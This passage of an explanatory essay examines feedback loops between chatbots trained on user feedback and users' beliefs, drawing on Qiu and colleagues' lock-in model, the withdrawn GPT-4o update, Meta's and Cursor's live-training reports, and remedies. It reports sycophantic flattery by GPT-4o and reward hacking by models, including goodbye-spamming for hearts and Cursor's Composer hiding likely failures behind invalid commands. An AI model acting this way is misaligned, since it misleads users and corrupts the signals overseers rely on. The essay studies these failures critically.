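In their mathematical model, one AI and N − 1 users try to estimate the same unknown number. At each step, all of them take a noisy measurement. The AI also learns what every user believes, and every user learns what the AI believes. The precision of a belief is 1 divided by its variance, so a confident belief has high precision. If p is the precision an agent has from its own measurements and q is the precision of its overall belief, then

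next q for the AI = p + λ₁ × (sum of the users' q)

next q for a user = p + λ₂ × (the AI's q)

Here λ₁ is the AI's trust in each user, and λ₂ is each user's trust in the AI. The value of λ₁ represents how strongly the developer trains on user preferences. With a trust of 0.1, the AI or user counts the other's evidence at a tenth of its stated strength.

Users double-count evidence because the AI's belief already includes what they told it, but they treat that belief as independent evidence. Each round trip therefore multiplies the old evidence by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group finds the true number if this product is at most 1 and settles on a false one if it exceeds 1.

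Suppose there are 100 users and both kinds of trust are 0.11, so the product of the three numbers is 1.21. Old evidence then grows by 21% every two steps, while new measurements arrive at a constant rate. Measurements from the first ten steps make up about 61% of the evidence behind the group's final belief, however long the group continues. The group keeps becoming more confident in its estimate even though the estimate has almost stopped improving.

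"False" here means only that the belief isn't exactly right. In this example, the final error would typically be 2–3% of the error in a single measurement, because the early mistakes of 100 people largely cancel out. The final error could be much larger if people began with the same mistake, but the model assumes that their errors are independent. The condition is easier to meet in a larger group. With a million users, trust of just over 0.001 on each side is enough, although Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows.

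#### Simulated conversations

Qiu and colleagues then simulated the loop in ordinary language. GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, played 100 people and an "authority". The authority read everyone's beliefs and sent back a summary, and the people updated their views according to how much they had been told to trust the authority. The four topics came from a Reddit debating forum and included population decline and campaign finance.

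In another model, each belief was a number from 0 to 1, where 0 and 1 represented two extreme positions from the forum. On every topic, the group converged near 0.1 or 0.9. In the debate about whether the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg should have retired earlier, opinions began in two camps with an average near 0.5, and after 200 rounds almost everyone was near 0.9.

This shows that the loop can produce agreement, but copies of one language model that defer to a single authority might agree anyway. A comparison with an authority that never learned from the group would show how much the loop adds. The simulated people also received no new evidence about the topics, and Qiu and colleagues say future simulations should include it.

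### The evidence from real conversations

Qiu and colleagues looked for the same effect in WildChat, a public collection of a year of conversations between 167,062 people and OpenAI's GPT models. They extracted about 5.4 million concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts in the same branches. Their main analysis used the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

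To measure the diversity of users' messages, they took pairs of concepts and found the smallest branch that contained both. If T is the number of concepts in the whole tree and B the number in that branch, diversity is

D = 1 − log(average of T/B) / log T

In a tree of a million concepts, D is 0.5 if the smallest branch containing each pair has 1,000 concepts. D is 1 if the concepts are unrelated and 0 if they are identical.

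Diversity showed a mixed trend over the year. It fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5-turbo, but it fell for both when Qiu and colleagues included all concepts.

Their stronger evidence comes from three dates on which the site switched to a newer version of GPT-4 or GPT-3.5-turbo. They fitted one curve to diversity before each switch and another after it, then tested whether the slope changed at the switch. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three switches, each time with a p-value below 0.05. Most other influences change gradually, so a sharp turn on the day of a switch suggests that the new version caused it. But the result for the last GPT-3.5-turbo update depended on the measure. On two other measures the fall was far from significant, and on a third, diversity rose.

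#### Controls and rival explanations

A change in who used the site could also have produced these results. To check this, Qiu and colleagues followed the most active 1% of users and estimated how diversity changed with each update, controlling for user identity, date, language, conversation length and how far each person was through their time on the site. All six versions of this analysis showed a fall in diversity, but only two were statistically significant. The main measure, which covered 181 users, had a p-value of 0.07. The six versions use overlapping data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among six separate studies would be.

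Even if the updates did reduce diversity, training on users' beliefs may not be the cause. A new version can also differ in style or ability. For example, if it gives longer answers, people may ask follow-up questions about one topic instead of moving to another. Their messages would become less varied even though their beliefs had not changed.

Users may also choose GPT-4 for harder tasks and GPT-3.5-turbo for simpler ones. Qiu and colleagues say this could explain part of the difference between the two trends, but probably not the large gap in moral and political concepts. Some users may have left for other companies' chatbots, but those companies' releases did not coincide with the switches.

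The data also do not show whether OpenAI trained the new versions on conversations like these. Qiu and colleagues assume that WildChat resembles ChatGPT use in general. The study is reasonable evidence that what people discuss with a chatbot can change after an update, and weak evidence that a feedback loop through training caused the change. It does not show that anyone came to believe something false. Qiu and colleagues describe their findings as early-stage evidence and call for randomised trials.

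### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

The fast route has a better-documented failure. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, because it had made the model sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and did not separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes, such as those to memory.

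OpenAI's automated tests had looked good, and so had an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. It finished the rollout on Friday 25 April and saw by Sunday that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

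OpenAI noticed the problem within days and had an earlier version to restore, so this was not lock-in. But the episode shows why random assignment alone is not enough. An A/B test can reliably show that people like a new version more, but if they like it because it flatters them, the test counts the fault as an improvement. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

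OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to block a launch over behavioural problems even when A/B tests look good.

### What developers have published about live training

#### Hearts and goodbyes at Meta

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with Meta's AI assistant. Users can attach a heart to an answer, and do so for about 0.1% of messages. Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict which answers would get a heart, then trained three versions of the assistant, giving the reward model's score a different weight in each. They randomly assigned users to these versions, with at least a million prompts for each.

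| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart as they end a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. The assistant learned to say goodbye, sometimes in every message. If Meta had kept training on the results, later data would have contained even more goodbyes that had received hearts.

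Two safeguards limited the drift. All three versions also trained on rewards for helpfulness and safety, based on expert annotators' judgements, and a penalty kept each version close to its starting model. Since every version had both safeguards, the experiment doesn't show how much worse the results would have been without them. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when an answer also scores well for helpfulness, but leave this for future work.

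#### Fifteen versions of a social chatbot

The longest published record comes from another Meta team. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Eight of these followed the public launch in July 2024. In week-long A/B tests, typically with 10% of traffic in each group, seven of the eight increased both the number of people who engaged and how much they engaged.

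Nie and colleagues use two of the remedies. They start training from a fixed model, Llama 3.1 70B, instead of the previous version. They take the main reward from trained annotators because they found users' reactions too noisy, and use predicted thumbs-ups and replies only to help select training examples. They also limit each character to 3% of the conversations they sample, and check whether training favours superficial features such as emojis or long answers.

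Version 12 still went wrong. A reward model scored its answers higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time on prompts from the public, but only 43.7% of the time on prompts from internal testers. In the live test, engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that they had trained too hard against an imperfect reward. They now aim for a win rate of about 60% under the reward model, and see a warning in any rate above 65% or a large gap between the two sets of prompts. The next three versions stayed within the limit and engagement rose again, but the threshold is only a rough guide because it is based on one failure.

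These safeguards protect engagement, the team's stated goal, so a character that slowly made its users more dependent or more extreme could pass all of these tests.

#### A new coding model every five hours

Cursor, which makes a programming tool, retrains its Composer model much faster. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the process, which Daily Dose of DS, a data-science site, dates to March 2026. Cursor collects billions of tokens from sessions with the model, turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the model's weights, and tests the result before releasing it. The cycle takes about five hours. In A/B tests, users kept 2.3% more of the model's edits and sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied replies.

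Two of the faults Cursor found were forms of selective labels. At first, Cursor discarded training examples in which Composer had issued an invalid command. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because those failures then went unrecorded. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. Composer also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the model was editing less and changed the reward.

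Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such tricks easier to catch, because these users are trying to get something done. That is plausible for code, which users can run, but less convincing for medical or political advice, where a user may never learn that a pleasing answer was wrong.

#### When users can't see the result

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested this difference directly with simulated users. Small language models worked on tasks by day and trained each night on the attempts a judge had accepted. The study included 127 runs, some lasting a simulated year.

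In online shopping tasks, where the user knew whether the purchase was right, one judge counted polite remarks from disappointed users as approval. Three of the five runs that used it collapsed. Another judge, which first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict, kept four of five runs close to the best possible result for two weeks. By day 60, those four runs had declined to the level of models that judged themselves, probably because they had too few examples to learn from.

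In customer-service tasks, users couldn't see whether the model had done what it promised. The judge interpreted their reactions correctly, but 80% of the examples it accepted were failures for which users had thanked the model. Interpreting feedback better can't fix this problem, because the users themselves lacked the information.

Other researchers train on stored conversations instead of a live loop. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a method in which a model learns from how it would revise an answer after seeing the user's next message. Training on WildChat conversations this way improved results on standard tests. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) also reports gains from stored conversations and proposes a continually updated model as a next step. Neither result shows what happens when the model's new answers change the next batch of conversations.

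### Randomising answers and versions

Language models already choose their words partly at random, but this doesn't give a developer the benefits of a randomised share. If a model endorses 99% of users' plans, 100 varied answers will contain only about one objection. Choosing words more randomly might change the phrasing of the other 99 without making them more critical.

The probability of a whole answer is also too small to use as a propensity. A 200-word answer in which each word had a 50% chance has a probability of about one in 10⁶⁰, and no log could contain enough similar answers to balance its weight. A developer could instead randomise one feature of the answer. For example, it could instruct the model to begin with the strongest objection to the user's plan for a random 1% of suitable requests, and record that 1% as the propensity. Nie and colleagues do something similar outside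 the live service by having annotators compare answers from several models and from special rewriting instructions. No one has tested whether randomising such features in live answers prevents drift.

By contrast, developers routinely assign users at random to different versions of a chatbot to compare reactions and engagement. They could use the same method to measure a chatbot's influence on beliefs and preferences. The developer would keep each user on one of two versions for several months, then ask both groups the same factual and political questions. It could also have them rate the same set of answers. If the groups rated these differently, the versions would have changed users' preferences, and therefore what a model would learn from their future ratings.

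If half of one group holds an opinion, detecting a two-percentage-point difference between the groups takes about 9,800 people in each. That is a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users, a figure given in OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. As in other tests for feedback, contact between the groups or a shared training log would hide part of the effect.

Qiu and colleagues say AI companies are best placed to run such trials. They suggest outside researchers could use a browser extension that randomly alters a chatbot's answers. For the A/B tests described above, the developers reported data on reactions, engagement and code edits, but not on changes in belief.

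### Outside preferences and a fixed starting point

Ratings from people who have not used the model can counter the fast route, because the model's past answers have not shaped their tastes. A developer should collect some before launch and more from new people later, since old ratings become dated. Paid annotators are only a partial substitute. Many may use chatbots at home, and if they judge conversations from the live service, the model has already influenced the users' questions.

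In Qiu and colleagues' model, relying more on outside data and less on users lowers λ₁. With 100 users and λ₂ at 0.11, reducing λ₁ from 0.11 to 0.08 lowers the product of the number of users, λ₁ and λ₂ from 1.21 to 0.88, which is below the threshold for lock-in. Real developers can't measure these quantities precisely, so the calculation shows the direction of the effect rather than a safe setting.

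The best direct evidence for restarting from a fixed model is still the small preference-training experiment by Roe and colleagues. Meta's 15 versions show that a commercial service can restart this way, but Nie and colleagues do not report a comparison with carried-over weights. OpenAI's return to an earlier GPT-4o shows that a saved version is useful in an emergency, though it doesn't test regular restarts.

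### What the remedies do not reach

#### Beliefs that have already changed

Suppose 50% of users prefer frank criticism to reassurance, but only 40% do after a year of using a flattering chatbot. The developer then restores the original weights, deletes the year's ratings and collects new ones. The restored model will learn from the new ratings that 40% want criticism, because the users' own preferences have changed.

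In the equations of Qiu and colleagues, too, the AI's next belief depends on its own measurements and the users' current beliefs, but not on its earlier beliefs. Erasing its memory therefore does not change its next belief.

Ratings from before launch would still show 50%, but it isn't obvious that the developer should use them. People may have changed their minds because they learned something true, or because of events unrelated to the chatbot. A long randomised comparison can show how much of the change the chatbot caused, but not which preference is better. It also needs a group that the chatbot has not influenced, which is hard to find once most people use chatbots.

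The developer also cannot easily reverse the change. It could show people better evidence or a wider range of views, but this would be another attempt to influence them, and they may not accept it. Qiu and colleagues leave developing remedies to future work.

#### Text from other companies' models

A developer can label its own model's output and keep it out of later training data, but it has no such labels for the output of competitors' models. Suppose 40% of newly collected web text is model-generated, and a quarter of that comes from the developer's own model. If the developer removes all of its own model's text, one third of the remaining text is still generated.

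A developer that randomised its own chatbot's answers would not make a competitor's more varied. Restarting the model helps only temporarily, because the developer must eventually move to a newer base model trained on recent web text. Older human text can't provide a view independent of chatbots on events that people have discussed only since chatbots became common.

Even if every company labelled its output, people would still repeat a chatbot's claims in their own words without a label, and this is the most ordinary form of the slow route.
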